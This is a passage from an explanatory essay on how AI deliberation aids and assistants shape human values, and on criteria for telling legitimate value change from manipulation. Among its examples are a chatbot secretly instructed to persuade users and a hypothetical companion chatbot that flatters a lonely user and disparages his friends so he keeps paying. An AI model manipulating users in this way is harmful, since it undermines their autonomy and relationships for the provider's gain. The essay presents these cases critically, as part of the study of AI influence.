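4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election, giving each member equal weight.
5. The members rank the leading statements themselves, and each writes a critique of the winner.
6. The system drafts revised statements in the light of the critiques, and the members vote again.

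The counting method favours statements that few people object to. Suppose that in a group of five, two members want a firm yes, two want a firm no, and all four rank a compromise second. The fifth member ranks the compromise first. The compromise then beats each of the other options by three votes to two, so it wins even though only one person likes it best.

The experiments involved more than 5,700 adults in the UK. The researchers recruited 75 groups and chose one member of each as mediator, giving them some training and a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and it shows only that the machine writes statements people like.

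Tessler and colleagues asked people for their positions before and after the discussions. They measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the rise is equivalent to one such move in every five groups. Agreement did not change in a comparison cohort of 372 people, who read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement.

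Participants' accounts suggest that some of the agreement came from wording. They reported moving closer to the group's opinion in 30% of rounds and not changing their view in 60%. Yet in two thirds of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than what they had first written. So in more than a third of rounds, people preferred the group's statement without reporting any move towards the group's opinion. The statement may have expressed their view better than they had, or been general enough for people with different views to accept.

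The comparison cohort rules out mere exposure to other opinions as the cause of the shift. It does not rule out social pressure, because nobody in it saw a text presented as the group's view. Tessler and colleagues did check whether people moved towards the majority more often when more of the statements leaned that way, and found no link. Views converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the procedure matters more than the AI.

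Finally, the researchers ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not move. The researchers tested whether slanted statements had caused the shifts and found a weak link that was not statistically significant, which they take as evidence against bias in the model. But every group used the same machine, so it is unknown whether opinions would have shifted the same way with another mediator.

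### Live facilitators

By 2026 language models were fast enough to take part in a group's live conversation. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to divide a total of $7,200 in real money among charities. In the larger of their two studies, each group discussed some choices with an AI facilitator and others without one.

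The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they changed where the money went, moving the share for some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Measuring agreement alone would have missed this change. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mostly because they felt it included everyone, although neither surveys nor transcripts showed more equal participation. They also reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the facilitator had influenced the result. The researchers had not planned the analysis of individual charities, so the 5.5-point figure needs a repeat study. Five-minute chats about charities are quite different from the Habermas Machine's private rounds of writing, so the study is not a failed replication of that work.

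*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI facilitator helped groups decide better, using a task with a right answer. Each member of a three-person group received different facts about three job candidates, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling those facts. The facilitator, which did not know the answer, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives when a group seemed to be agreeing too soon. All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6% of the 46 groups without a facilitator and in 56.5% of the 92 groups with one.

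Part of this gain may be due to agreement. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, and a group counted as wrong if only two of its three members chose correctly. Some evidence suggests that discussion improved too. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without one. Groups whose members each had a private facilitator revealed 1.9, which was not a significant improvement, yet they chose correctly just as often.

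### Asking which value is wiser

The Habermas Machine is designed to find a statement that a group can accept now. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object to aligning AI to the average of present opinion, because people's values improve as they meet new situations and better understand what matters to them. An average would discard the insights of those who had learned the most. Their alternative, moral graph elicitation, is meant to record the direction of that learning.

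They use "value" in a narrower sense than psychologists do, for the things a person attends to in a certain kind of choice because they matter in themselves. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the intimacy counts as a value. The procedure runs as follows:

1. A participant picks a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion.
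2. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, interviews the participant about what to pay attention to when answering. If the participant replies with a slogan, it asks about choices in the participant's own life.
3. GPT-4 summarises the answers on a "values card", which the participant can edit.
4. GPT-4 writes short stories about people who move from one participant's value to another's, and participants say whether the person in the story became wiser.
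5. If most of them say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one. The values and arrows together form the moral graph.

Here, one value is "wiser" than another in some context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, either because the new value makes clear what was important about the old one or because it balances the old one against other concerns. In the finished graph, for instance, helping users articulate their own understanding ranks as wiser than giving them a list of different viewpoints.

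The researchers rank the values with PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages, which gives more credit for beating a highly ranked value. Suppose three values each lose to "offer comfort", and "offer comfort" loses to "help her find her own answer". Counting wins would put "offer comfort" first, by three to one. PageRank puts "help her find her own answer" first, because it beat the strongest competitor. This can bring uncommon insights to the top. In the trial, the value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion rose in the ranking as more people took part.

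Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. The typical participant finished in 15 minutes, and the resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. When shown where their own value had ended up, 89% of participants thought its position was fair. The researchers also ran two comparison exercises on Polis, the voting platform that Anthropic had used for its public constitution. Participants in the moral graph trial gave higher ratings on every relevant question about legitimacy. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. But the trial did not measure participants' own values before and after, so it cannot show whether those values changed.

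Its main weakness is that GPT-4 writes the stories, and the researchers instruct it to make each transition look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and call for more work on the problem. A simple test would be to have the model write an equally good story in the opposite direction, in which someone grows by giving up the supposedly wiser value. If most people approved of that story too, the arrow between the two values would reflect the model's writing more than people's moral judgement. This matters more because the values are ranked with PageRank, where one arrow between two top values can decide which comes first.

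The designers hope that a superintelligent AI could one day add its own values to the graph, while people check each step by reading its stories. But an AI that could discover better values could probably also write persuasive stories about worse ones.

### Assistants that ask questions

A Socratic assistant works with one person at a time. It asks questions and leaves the person to supply the reasons and conclusions. If Alice wonders whether to give up her diet, the assistant might ask what she hoped to gain from it, what she knows rather than assumes about her health, and what a friend who disagreed with her would say.

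Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested this design on 1,173 Americans. In groups of three, participants discussed facial recognition by police, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) or federal funding for public broadcasting. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with an AI instructed to stay neutral and not pressure them to change their minds. Others answered much the same questions in writing without AI, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

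The researchers scored each discussion on criteria such as how well people justified their claims and whether they treated counterarguments with respect. Groups that had reflected with the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control groups and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected in writing. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start. The language model that had questioned the participants also scored the discussions, so it may have favoured a style of argument it had encouraged. Li and colleagues reduced this worry somewhat by comparing its scores with those of another model and having people check 108 messages.

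They also tracked opinions, on a seven-point scale:

| | Reflection with AI | Written reflection | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Average movement before the discussion | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average movement from start to finish | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Narrowing of the widest gap in the group during the discussion | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

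People who reflected with the AI changed their minds earlier, but by the end everyone had moved about equally far and in similar directions. Li and colleagues conclude that the AI did not systematically steer anyone. That is a reasonable reading for people who go on to talk with others, but someone who consults an assistant alone has no later discussion in which other people can challenge the result. Their situation is closer to the second row of the table, where the AI group had moved nearly twice as far as the control group.

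Instructing a tool to be neutral does not ensure that it leaves people's values unchanged. Rahman and colleagues found that a neutral thinking partner briefly shifted people's value priorities. Li and colleagues stress that they designed their assistant to be non-directive and that ordinary chatbots, which are built to answer questions, may behave differently.

### Who chooses what people consider

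In each of these designs, the AI influences which considerations people see. The Habermas Machine drafts many statements and shows people only a few. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers how much people would like each statement instead of asking them. If no draft includes a position that members would have chosen, they can raise it only in a critique. A Socratic assistant's choice of questions has a similar influence. Alice may reach one conclusion if the assistant asks first about her health, and another if it asks first about dinners with her friends.

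In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) concede that the original system had no mechanism for producing a representative range of drafts, and that its predictions may be less accurate for people who write non-standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. This would help with errors about people's existing views, but it would not help someone notice a consideration that none of the drafts mentioned.

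Other critics object to agreement as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, because Habermas treated consensus as a precondition of the right kind of discussion and did not think discussion should be organised to produce it. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine gives people a secondary role, since they never talk to one another and a model writes the text they vote on.

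The designers, Tessler and colleagues, reply that people can share common ground without holding the same opinion. They use the term for propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe them. A group statement can also record what the members still disagree about, and people remain free to reject it. They add that participants almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure. This is a good answer to the charge that the machine forces a consensus, but it makes the statements less useful for alignment. If people accept a statement only so that the conversation can continue, a developer who trains an AI on it learns little about what they value.

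Scale creates a further problem. Tessler and colleagues accept that a machine designed to win approval from thousands of people might produce short, bland statements. They propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further rounds. But if 100 of the residents share an unusual view and are spread evenly, each table has only one of them. If every table's statement leaves out their view, it never reaches the later rounds. This kind of exclusion didn't happen in the original groups of about five, where minorities made up 29% of members on average and their opinions had a weight of 36% in the revised statements. Results from larger groups are less encouraging. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), language models summarised 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, and every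 model represented people who considered themselves in the minority less well than the rest.

The participants may also not represent the people an AI will serve. Most people who tested the Habermas Machine came from an online recruitment site, and too few of them were over 65, although the results held up in the representative assembly. The moral graph trial included only Americans. In public use, some participants would misstate their views to influence the result, and Tessler and colleagues consider it an open question whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes were real.

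Deliberation also takes time that many people do not have. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that AI has made mediation faster without reducing the reading and writing that participants must do, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. This might make decisions fairer by including people who would otherwise stay away. But if people form their values partly by deliberating, those who send a representative miss the part of the process that was supposed to improve their values.

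### Telling reflection from steering

Satisfaction and trust are poor evidence of good reflection. In the charity study, participants trusted the process more where the facilitator had influenced the outcome. In the Hong Kong experiment by Teng and colleagues, people found a chatbot secretly instructed to persuade them just as likeable and convincing as one that chatted about something else. How long a change of opinion lasts is not decisive either, because the effects of a careful weekend of deliberation can fade while a manipulated opinion persists.

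A better test is to vary the tool and keep everything else the same. Suppose 40% of people support a policy at the start, and researchers randomly assign each person to one of three mediators. If support ends at 52% with each mediator, the arguments or the act of discussing them probably caused the change. If it ends at 44%, 52% and 60%, the average is the same, but the result depends heavily on which mediator people got. One of the groups should have a human mediator, because models from different companies can share a bias. Researchers could vary the order of the questions in the same way.

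Researchers could also test whether the reasons matter. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,269 people read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. The advice influenced people's judgements whether or not it came with an argument. A deliberation aid should instead change people's minds less when researchers replace its arguments or questions with weaker ones.

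The experiments with deliberation aids described here took their final measurements when the sessions ended, so a developer who wants to train an assistant on people's considered views does not know whether those people will still hold them by the time the assistant is in use. Experiments meant to inform alignment should keep measuring participants' views for months and include a control group, as in deliberative polling.

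## Telling acceptable value change from unacceptable

Developers need a way to tell growth from manipulation whether they let an AI change people's values, as with a deliberation aid, or forbid it to influence them at all. Such a ban usually protects the inaction baseline, meaning the values people would have if the AI did nothing, but other people and companies shape those values. If advertising would have drawn a man into gambling, the AI has to let it happen, and the developer has in effect accepted the advertisers' influence. The developer must also decide what counts as influence, since even an honest answer about how gamblers' lives turn out may change what the man cares about.

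### The value change problem

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that AI designers have to avoid both causing illegitimate changes in human values and preventing legitimate ones. The argument has three premises: human values are malleable, some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems can increasingly affect which changes occur.

On the first premise, Ammann counts a change as genuine only if the person's values could have developed differently. Otherwise the person may only be discovering a value they had all along. A child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or to believe that only a strong state can keep the peace, and nothing about her as a child determines which. Adults also face situations they don't yet have values about. If artificial wombs become available, people will have to form new views about parenthood.

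A sceptic could reply that only surface values change. Someone who values a yellow box because it contains chocolates loses interest once the box is empty, but still likes chocolate. Perhaps a man who comes to love poetry has likewise just found a new source of pleasure. Ammann answers that we can always invent a deeper, constant value afterwards, and that knowing that the man always loved pleasure would not help us predict whether he takes up poetry or jazz.

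The second premise concerns how values change, not whether the new values are good. Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where an election can be legitimate no matter who wins. Judging the new values directly is hard because the person's standards have changed along with them.

In Ammann's main example, two people come to love jazz. Daniel is so bored by it that he falls asleep at a concert, but he suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and gradually learns to love it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Since both end up with the same taste, the difference in acceptability must lie in the process. Ammann identifies this difference as self-determination, meaning how far the person directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it.

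A third person, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system shows them many videos about it. Nobody coerced Finley, but they never set out to learn about jazz, and the company chose the videos with its profits in mind. Ammann places this case between the other two, so legitimacy can be a matter of degree.

The third premise is easy to support because AI systems already affect what information people see and how they think about it. Ammann worries that these systems also have an incentive to cause illegitimate change. An assistant that predicts what its user wants can improve its results by making the user more predictable. For example, if the user's tastes narrow to burgers and fries, the assistant's predictions about dinner will rarely be wrong. One critic replied that most recommender systems are myopic and can make people less predictable. Ammann agreed that the pressure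 towards predictability comes partly from the businesses that use these systems.

Ammann uses the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of "value collapse" to explain how AI can prevent legitimate change. People who express a value as a metric start to overlook what the metric doesn't capture. A recruiter who reads an unusual job application may realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong kind of person. If an AI filters applications by the firm's existing criteria, nobody reads that application and the criteria stay as they are. Ammann considers this a moral harm, partly because, as John Stuart Mill argued in defence of liberty, people have often been wrong about what is valuable and so should protect their ability to change their minds.

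### Objections to the argument

One reader objected that people's core values are, by definition, those they do not want to change. On this view, Ammann describes change in lesser values that serve the core ones, and alignment only requires finding and protecting the core. The reader conceded that real people are not coherent enough to have an unchanging core. Sorting values into the two groups would also be hard. Some people value eating only as a way to stay alive, others value it for its own sake, and many have never thought about which is true of them. A developer who locked in the wrong group would make the mistake permanent. The core the reader proposes also includes views about how other values should change, and anyone who holds such views already distinguishes acceptable change from unacceptable.

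Another objection is that someone may want to commit to a change that they cannot safely stop halfway, like crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to pause. Ammann's criterion counts against such a change because the person cannot alter course, even if they would approve of it both now and after long reflection. Ammann acknowledges that this is a strong objection but doubts that anyone could know what the person would approve of after long reflection, or that there is only one answer.

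Committing in advance to limit changes in one's own values can also cause problems. A reader raised a thought experiment in which Gandhi can earn a million dollars by taking a pill that makes him 1% more like a murderer. After one pill, he is slightly more willing to take the next. He could sign an agreement beforehand limiting how many he may take, but his later self would object to the limit. The reader was unsure whether the agreement would be legitimate.

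Antidepressants are an obvious counterexample to a rule the same reader considered, that any direct interference with the brain is illegitimate. Consent seems to explain why antidepressants are acceptable, but this explanation seems to fail when a patient suffers a severe effect that nobody predicted. The reader also pointed out that people often absorb the values of a new social circle without deciding to, and that this is mostly harmless. If value change were acceptable only when people chose it themselves, much of ordinary social life would be unacceptable.

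Ammann accepts that the criterion rules out some beneficial changes. It would not allow someone to press a button that makes everyone in the world peaceful, because nobody would have directed their own change. Ammann is willing to give up such benefits because a world without the criterion could be far worse.

### Five cases

Self-determination combines several conditions that do not always go together. A developer could ask whether the person approves of the change beforehand, whether they approve afterwards, whether the influence is open, whether they can reverse course, and whether they can assess the reasons for changing. These criteria give different answers in the following cases:

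- **Addiction.** A patient takes painkillers for a back injury and comes to want the drug more than his work or his family.
- **Education.** A school makes a bored ten-year-old read novels, and she comes to love literature.
- **Religious conversion.** An unbeliever goes to church with a friend, and a year later his faith is the centre of his life.
- **Parenthood.** A woman who has always put her career first decides to have a child, and then cares about the child more than anything else.
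- **A persuasive companion.** A chatbot keeps telling a lonely user that it understands him better than his friends do. He comes to prefer its company, and so he keeps paying for it.

Most people would probably object to the first and last of these changes and accept the other three.

### Approval beforehand

Requiring a person's approval beforehand would rule out the patient's addiction and probably the lonely user's loss of interest in his friends. But the ten-year-old would have refused to read the novels, and the unbeliever might have been appalled at the thought of his future faith. If people could change only in ways they already approved of, they could never correct a value they were wrong to hold.

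Parenthood raises a different problem, which the philosopher L. A. Paul made famous in 2014. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul calls an experience transformative if people learn something from it that they could not have learned otherwise and it also changes their core preferences. A woman without children cannot know what being a parent will be like for her, or what she will care about as a parent. Her agreement to have a child is therefore not informed approval of the values that will follow.

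Some philosophers think a woman can know more about parenthood before having a child than Paul allows. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling has evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul replies that such a person may already have had the transformative experience. Others suggest relying on statistics, but Sarah Moss points out that a person needs to know which statistics apply to her. Suppose half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who has not decided about the epidural cannot simply conclude that her own chance is 50%.

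Even if Paul is right, the woman can approve of the process. She knows that having a child will change her deeply, and she chooses it anyway. An AI could ask for the same kind of approval by telling people that long-term use tends to change what they want from friendship, even if it cannot predict how a given user will change.

### Approval afterwards

Asking people afterwards whether they are glad their values changed does not always separate acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. People changed by parenthood, religious conversion or reading mostly say yes, but so does a lonely user who now enjoys a chatbot more than he ever enjoyed his friends.

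Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein of how an influence can produce the approval that seems to justify it. A default puts Mary in a cheap health insurance plan with limited cover, and she is happy with it. If the default had put her in a more expensive plan, she would have preferred that one. A survey of 1,000 people like Mary would find all of them satisfied under either default. The result could not help anyone choose between the defaults, because approval afterwards is evidence only if people would have disapproved of a worse option.

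Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, distinguishes several uses of the test of whether people judge themselves better off. It works well when a nudge helps people get what they already wanted or overcome a lack of self-control, but it is inconclusive when the nudge itself creates the later preference. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same problem in life-changing decisions, where people may be happy with their choice whichever way they decide. For example, a woman who is glad she had a child might have been just as glad to have stayed childless.

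People can also come to approve of having less. In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, uses the term "adaptive preference" for a preference that has changed to fit what is available. In a preface to a later edition, Richard Holton explains that if preferences could adapt without limit, every policy would satisfy everyone, so the aim of satisfying people's desires would give no reason to choose one policy over another. The fox would also have been better off with the grapes. Similarly, a chatbot that stops a lonely man from wanting friends leaves him satisfied but still without friends.

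A developer might look for a deeper kind of approval, for example by asking whether people want the preferences they have. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) discusses a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman in which this test fails. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband hates washing the dishes and wishes she did not mind it. If she came to like it, her preferences would match her idea of a good wife, but that idea came from the same upbringing.

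But rejecting every adaptive preference would be a mistake. Donald Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) that many are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal distinguishes these from the rest. An injured runner who comes to love coaching has good reason to keep the new preference. The runner's appraisal is useful evidence because nobody set out to shape it, but a person's appraisal is much weaker evidence when a company profits from the new preference.

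### Openness about the influence

Colburn thinks adaptive preferences are troubling because they result from covert influence. He counts an influence as covert if it explains a person's preference only while the person is unaware of it. He borrows the example of a cinema that flashes advertisements for ice cream too briefly for the audience to notice. People leave their seats wanting ice cream and believe they want it for its taste. The fox is in a similar position, since he could not sincerely call the grapes sour if he knew he thought so only because they were out of reach.

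This lets Colburn distinguish the fox from someone who deliberately learns to want what they can have, which Elster calls character planning. Such a person knows why their preferences are changing. Luc Bovens argues instead, in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes does not. But the obedient wife's preferences would become more coherent if she learned to like washing dishes, so coherence seems a less reliable sign than openness that a change is acceptable.

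Openness works well as a test in most of the five cases. A teacher can explain why she assigns novels, and the friend can say that he hopes for a conversion. The chatbot would probably have less influence if it told the user that it criticises their friends because lonely people renew their subscriptions.

The criterion fails for addiction, because painkillers are just as addictive to someone who knows how they work. Some AI influence may also affect people who know about it. When Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested a biased writing tool, warning people about the bias did not stop their attitudes from shifting. These cases don't contradict Colburn, who presents the absence of covert influence only as a necessary condition for independence. He also allows people to choose covert methods openly. For example, someone who wants to enjoy exercise could ask an assistant to make them enjoy it by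 whatever hidden technique works.

### The ability to reverse course

Another criterion is whether the person can reverse the change. An addict cannot easily stop, and Elsa's cult works to prevent her from turning back, whereas a convert can usually leave his church. This criterion matches Ammann's idea of self-determination most closely, but parenthood fails it because nobody can undo having a child.

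A way out also does little for someone who no longer wants to use it, like the lonely user who can delete the chatbot at any time. Gradual change makes this worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in love, no single coffee or dinner transforms anyone, yet after decades together two people may have changed in ways they could never have imagined. Likewise, the lonely user could have stopped after any conversation, but he may never have considered where the conversations were leading. A developer could help by having the chatbot occasionally remind him what he wanted from it when he signed up.

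### Reasons the person can assess

The last criterion is that people change for reasons they can examine and reject. It rules out addiction, since a drug's effect doesn't depend on reasons. It also rules out the chatbot's influence if that depends on flattery. But Daniel had no good reason to love jazz when he started listening, and the ten-year-old could not have understood what people see in novels.

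The philosopher Agnes Callard's account of aspiration loosens the criterion enough to include Daniel. An aspirant acts on what she calls "proleptic" reasons, which rest on a partial and indirect grasp of something good. Daniel sees that his friend loves jazz and suspects that he is missing something. As he listens, he can check whether he was right and give up if he finds nothing. On Callard's view, this is a rational way to acquire a value.

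Aspiration describes some conversions well, and much of education once pupils become curious. It fits parenthood less well, because people do not usually come to love a child by testing a suspicion that there is something valuable in it. A manipulator can also exploit aspiration. Elsa may have sensed something valuable in the cult when she joined, and a chatbot can always promise its user will understand later. The promise is more credible if the person can compare what they find with the views of people who have nothing to gain.

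The table gives each criterion's verdict on the five changes:

| | Approval beforehand | Approval afterwards | Open influence | Able to reverse course | Reasons to assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | Fails | Often fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Education | Fails | Passes | Passes | Partly | Increasingly, as she learns |
| Conversion | Usually fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Disputed |
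| Parenthood | Passes for the process only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Mostly fails |
| Companion | Fails | Passes | Probably fails | In theory | Fails if it relies on flattery |

No single criterion gives the expected answer in all these cases, but a combination does. A change could be acceptable if the influence is open and the person either can turn back or agreed beforehand to a process they knew they could not undo. This allows parenthood and self-binding, and rules out addiction and the chatbot. Gandhi's agreement to one pill would not count as agreement to the twentieth, because the earlier pills would have changed his values by then. The rule was made to fit these cases, though, so it could fail in others. It also does not settle how much choice a child should have.

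### Constraints on the path of a person's preferences

Kanwal and Tran turn criteria like these into mathematical limits on an AI. Their system tries to improve an estimate of a person's well-being, but may only use policies that satisfy five constraints:

1. **Inner coherence:** the total conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values stays below a limit.
2. **Reflective endorsement:** at the end of the period, the person's dissatisfaction with how things went stays below a limit.
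3. **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences stay close to a baseline.
4. **Epistemic integrity:** the factual beliefs that shape the person's preferences are not expected to become less accurate.
5. **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the AI is about what the person wants, the more it protects their future options.

They write the bounded influence constraint as follows:

gap(t) = distance between the person's expected preferences at time t with the AI and under the baseline

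sum of gap(t) over the whole period ≤ B, and gap(t) ≤ δ at every step

B is the total influence allowed, and δ is the most allowed at any one time. Suppose a tutor raises a pupil's enjoyment of mathematics from 20 to 50 on a 100-point scale in the first week, and it stays there. Under the baseline it would have stayed at 20, so the gap is 30 points every week. If B is 1,000, the tutor exceeds it in week 34, although the pupil's enjoyment has not changed since week 1. The constraint therefore penalises lasting change most heavily, which is sensible for manipulation but awkward for education, whose effects are meant to last.

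The formula has two other gaps. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits only the distance from the baseline, so preferences may jump by almost δ in a single step. The formula also compares expected preferences, so it can miss changes that cancel out on average. If an AI is equally likely to push a political moderate 40 points left or right, the expected position does not move and the measured influence is zero. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes, as Carroll and colleagues do in their definition of influence, would detect the push.

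The other constraints have the same weaknesses as the criteria they resemble. Reflective endorsement relies on the person's final preferences, so the lonely user satisfies it. The obedient wife would do better on inner coherence if she stopped minding the dishes. A chatbot that lied about the user's friends would violate epistemic integrity, but one that won him over with charm alone might not. Bounded influence would then have to be his main protection. None of the constraints requires prior approval or openness, so an AI could secretly shift someone's preferences within the limits.

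Kanwal and Tran do not specify the limits or the baseline. They suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison in education, and they accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for addiction, discrimination or violence, where protecting people's agency may require intervening. They criticise Carroll and colleagues' "unambiguously desirable" test because it leads to inaction too often, but a strict limit on influence could have the same effect.

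### Who could measure this, and who would set the limits?

Preferences are difficult to measure, partly because the wording of a question can affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they are told how many patients survive than when they are told how many die, even though the numbers are equivalent.

The baseline is even harder to establish, because nobody can observe how the same person's values would have developed without the AI. A company could use a randomised trial to show that its chatbot has little effect on users' values on average, but not that it did not change a particular user's values.

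Some criteria are easier to test. To test openness, researchers could tell half of a chatbot's users how it influences them and see whether the effect disappears. To test whether people can turn back, they could ask users to stop using it for a month, then compare how many want to return with how many had expected to. Factual beliefs are easiest to check when they concern upcoming events, because researchers can score people's forecasts.

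Even perfect measurements would not settle how much influence to allow. Users could set their own limits, but an AI may change their views about what the limits should be. A waiting period before users could loosen a limit would help keep them from doing so because of a passing mood or one persuasive conversation. Companies know most about their products, but some profit from influence, and they can rewrite the rules they publish about it. Governments can bind companies, but they also have an interest in what citizens value.

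Users could reasonably decide how much they want an AI to change them, while a body independent of the company enforces a few rules about concealment and the ability to leave. Kanwal and Tran suggest making requirements stricter as a system's influence grows. A spell-checker would then need almost no oversight, while a companion that someone talks to every day would need a lot.

### Can an AI be neutral?

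Many developers would prefer not to judge people's values. In *Behavioral welfare economics*, Sunstein argues for humility and a working presumption in favour of respecting people's choices. People usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, who may also have their own motives. The argument is stronger for a company whose AI talks to believers and atheists in many countries. If the company trained the AI to treat some conversions as progress and others as decline, it would take sides in disputes it has no authority to settle.

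Kanwal and Tran reply that systems that structure people's interactions are never neutral. Every design makes some actions easier and others harder, and over time this affects what people want. Whoever sets the default for Mary's insurance will influence which plan she prefers, even if they choose it at random. Similarly, an assistant that answers a question about God has to mention some considerations before others and leave many out.

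A developer can still be neutral in a more limited way, by judging how people change rather than what they come to value. The AI would then treat Daniel the same way if careful listening had led him to stop loving jazz. But this approach puts self-determination above obedience and tradition, which is itself a judgement about values. Colburn admits that his account will not persuade anyone who thinks autonomy is unimportant.

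A rule about how values change leaves room for more ways of life than a rule about which values people end up with. For example, it lets an assistant help a monk keep his vows if he openly chose a life of obedience. But it cannot accommodate a community that wants its children never to hear about other ways to live. If one of those children asks the assistant about other ways to live, both answering and refusing will affect what the child comes to value, and the developer has to choose which the assistant does.

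## What a wrong assumption does to a whole society

When developers decide how an assistant answers a child who asks about other ways to live, their decision affects every child who asks it that question. At this scale, developers can go wrong in two opposite ways. If they treat values as fixed, their systems may hold a society to views it would otherwise have outgrown. Assistants trained on the opinions of 1800, for example, would have helped slaveholders defend slavery. If developers treat values as open to change and do nothing to protect them, their systems may move a society away from views it had good reason to keep. For instance, people might gradually stop caring about privacy because assistants work better for users who share everything.

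### Small effects on many people

Most influences on people's values differ from person to person, so they largely cancel out across a population. One teacher makes her pupils more traditional and another makes his less so. Suppose ten million people each shift by a random amount, typically 1 point on a 100-point scale. Their average will move by only about 0.0003 points. If they all use one AI model that pushes each of them 0.1 points in the same direction, nobody will notice the change in themselves, but the average will move about 300 times as far.

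A small shift in the average can also matter a lot at the extremes. Suppose attitudes to political violence follow a bell curve, and only people more than two standard deviations above the average, 2.3% of the population, would support it. If everyone moves up by a tenth of a standard deviation, the share rises to 2.9%. In a country with 50 million adults, that means about 300,000 more supporters.

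When Rahman and colleagues tested chatbots from three companies, all three shifted people's priorities the same way, though only briefly. Competition between AI companies would help if their models instead pushed people in different directions.

### Assistants that remember who people were

Tomašev and colleagues simulated a society in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant updates its record M of the user's values V at speed λ, and the user's values change at each step too:

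change in V = random exploration + pull towards neighbours + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

E is the set of values that best suit current conditions, and w is how quickly people learn from experience. For example, as a population ages, old expectations about who looks after elderly parents may stop working, and people adjust. The term α(M − V) is the assistant's influence, which pulls users back towards its record of them. The main simulations had 1,000 users and 60 dimensions of value, 40 shared by everyone and 20 specific to local groups.

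If conditions change at a steady speed v, users end up trailing behind them by a constant distance. With the standard settings, α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002, we can work out this lag for a single user, leaving out exploration and neighbours:

1. The record has to move 0.002 per step to keep up. It closes a tenth of its gap to the user each time, so it must trail the user by 0.02.
2. The assistant therefore pulls the user back by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 per step.
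3. To move forward by 0.002 in spite of this pull, the user has to learn 0.004 per step.
4. Learning closes a twentieth of the gap between the user and current conditions, so that gap must be 0.004 / 0.05 = 0.08.

The general formula is

lag = (α + λ)v / (λw)

Without the assistant's pull, the lag would be v / w = 0.04. The assistant thus doubles the delay, from 20 steps to 40. Updating the record faster removes most of the extra lag:

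| Assistant's pull (α) | Updating speed (λ) | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
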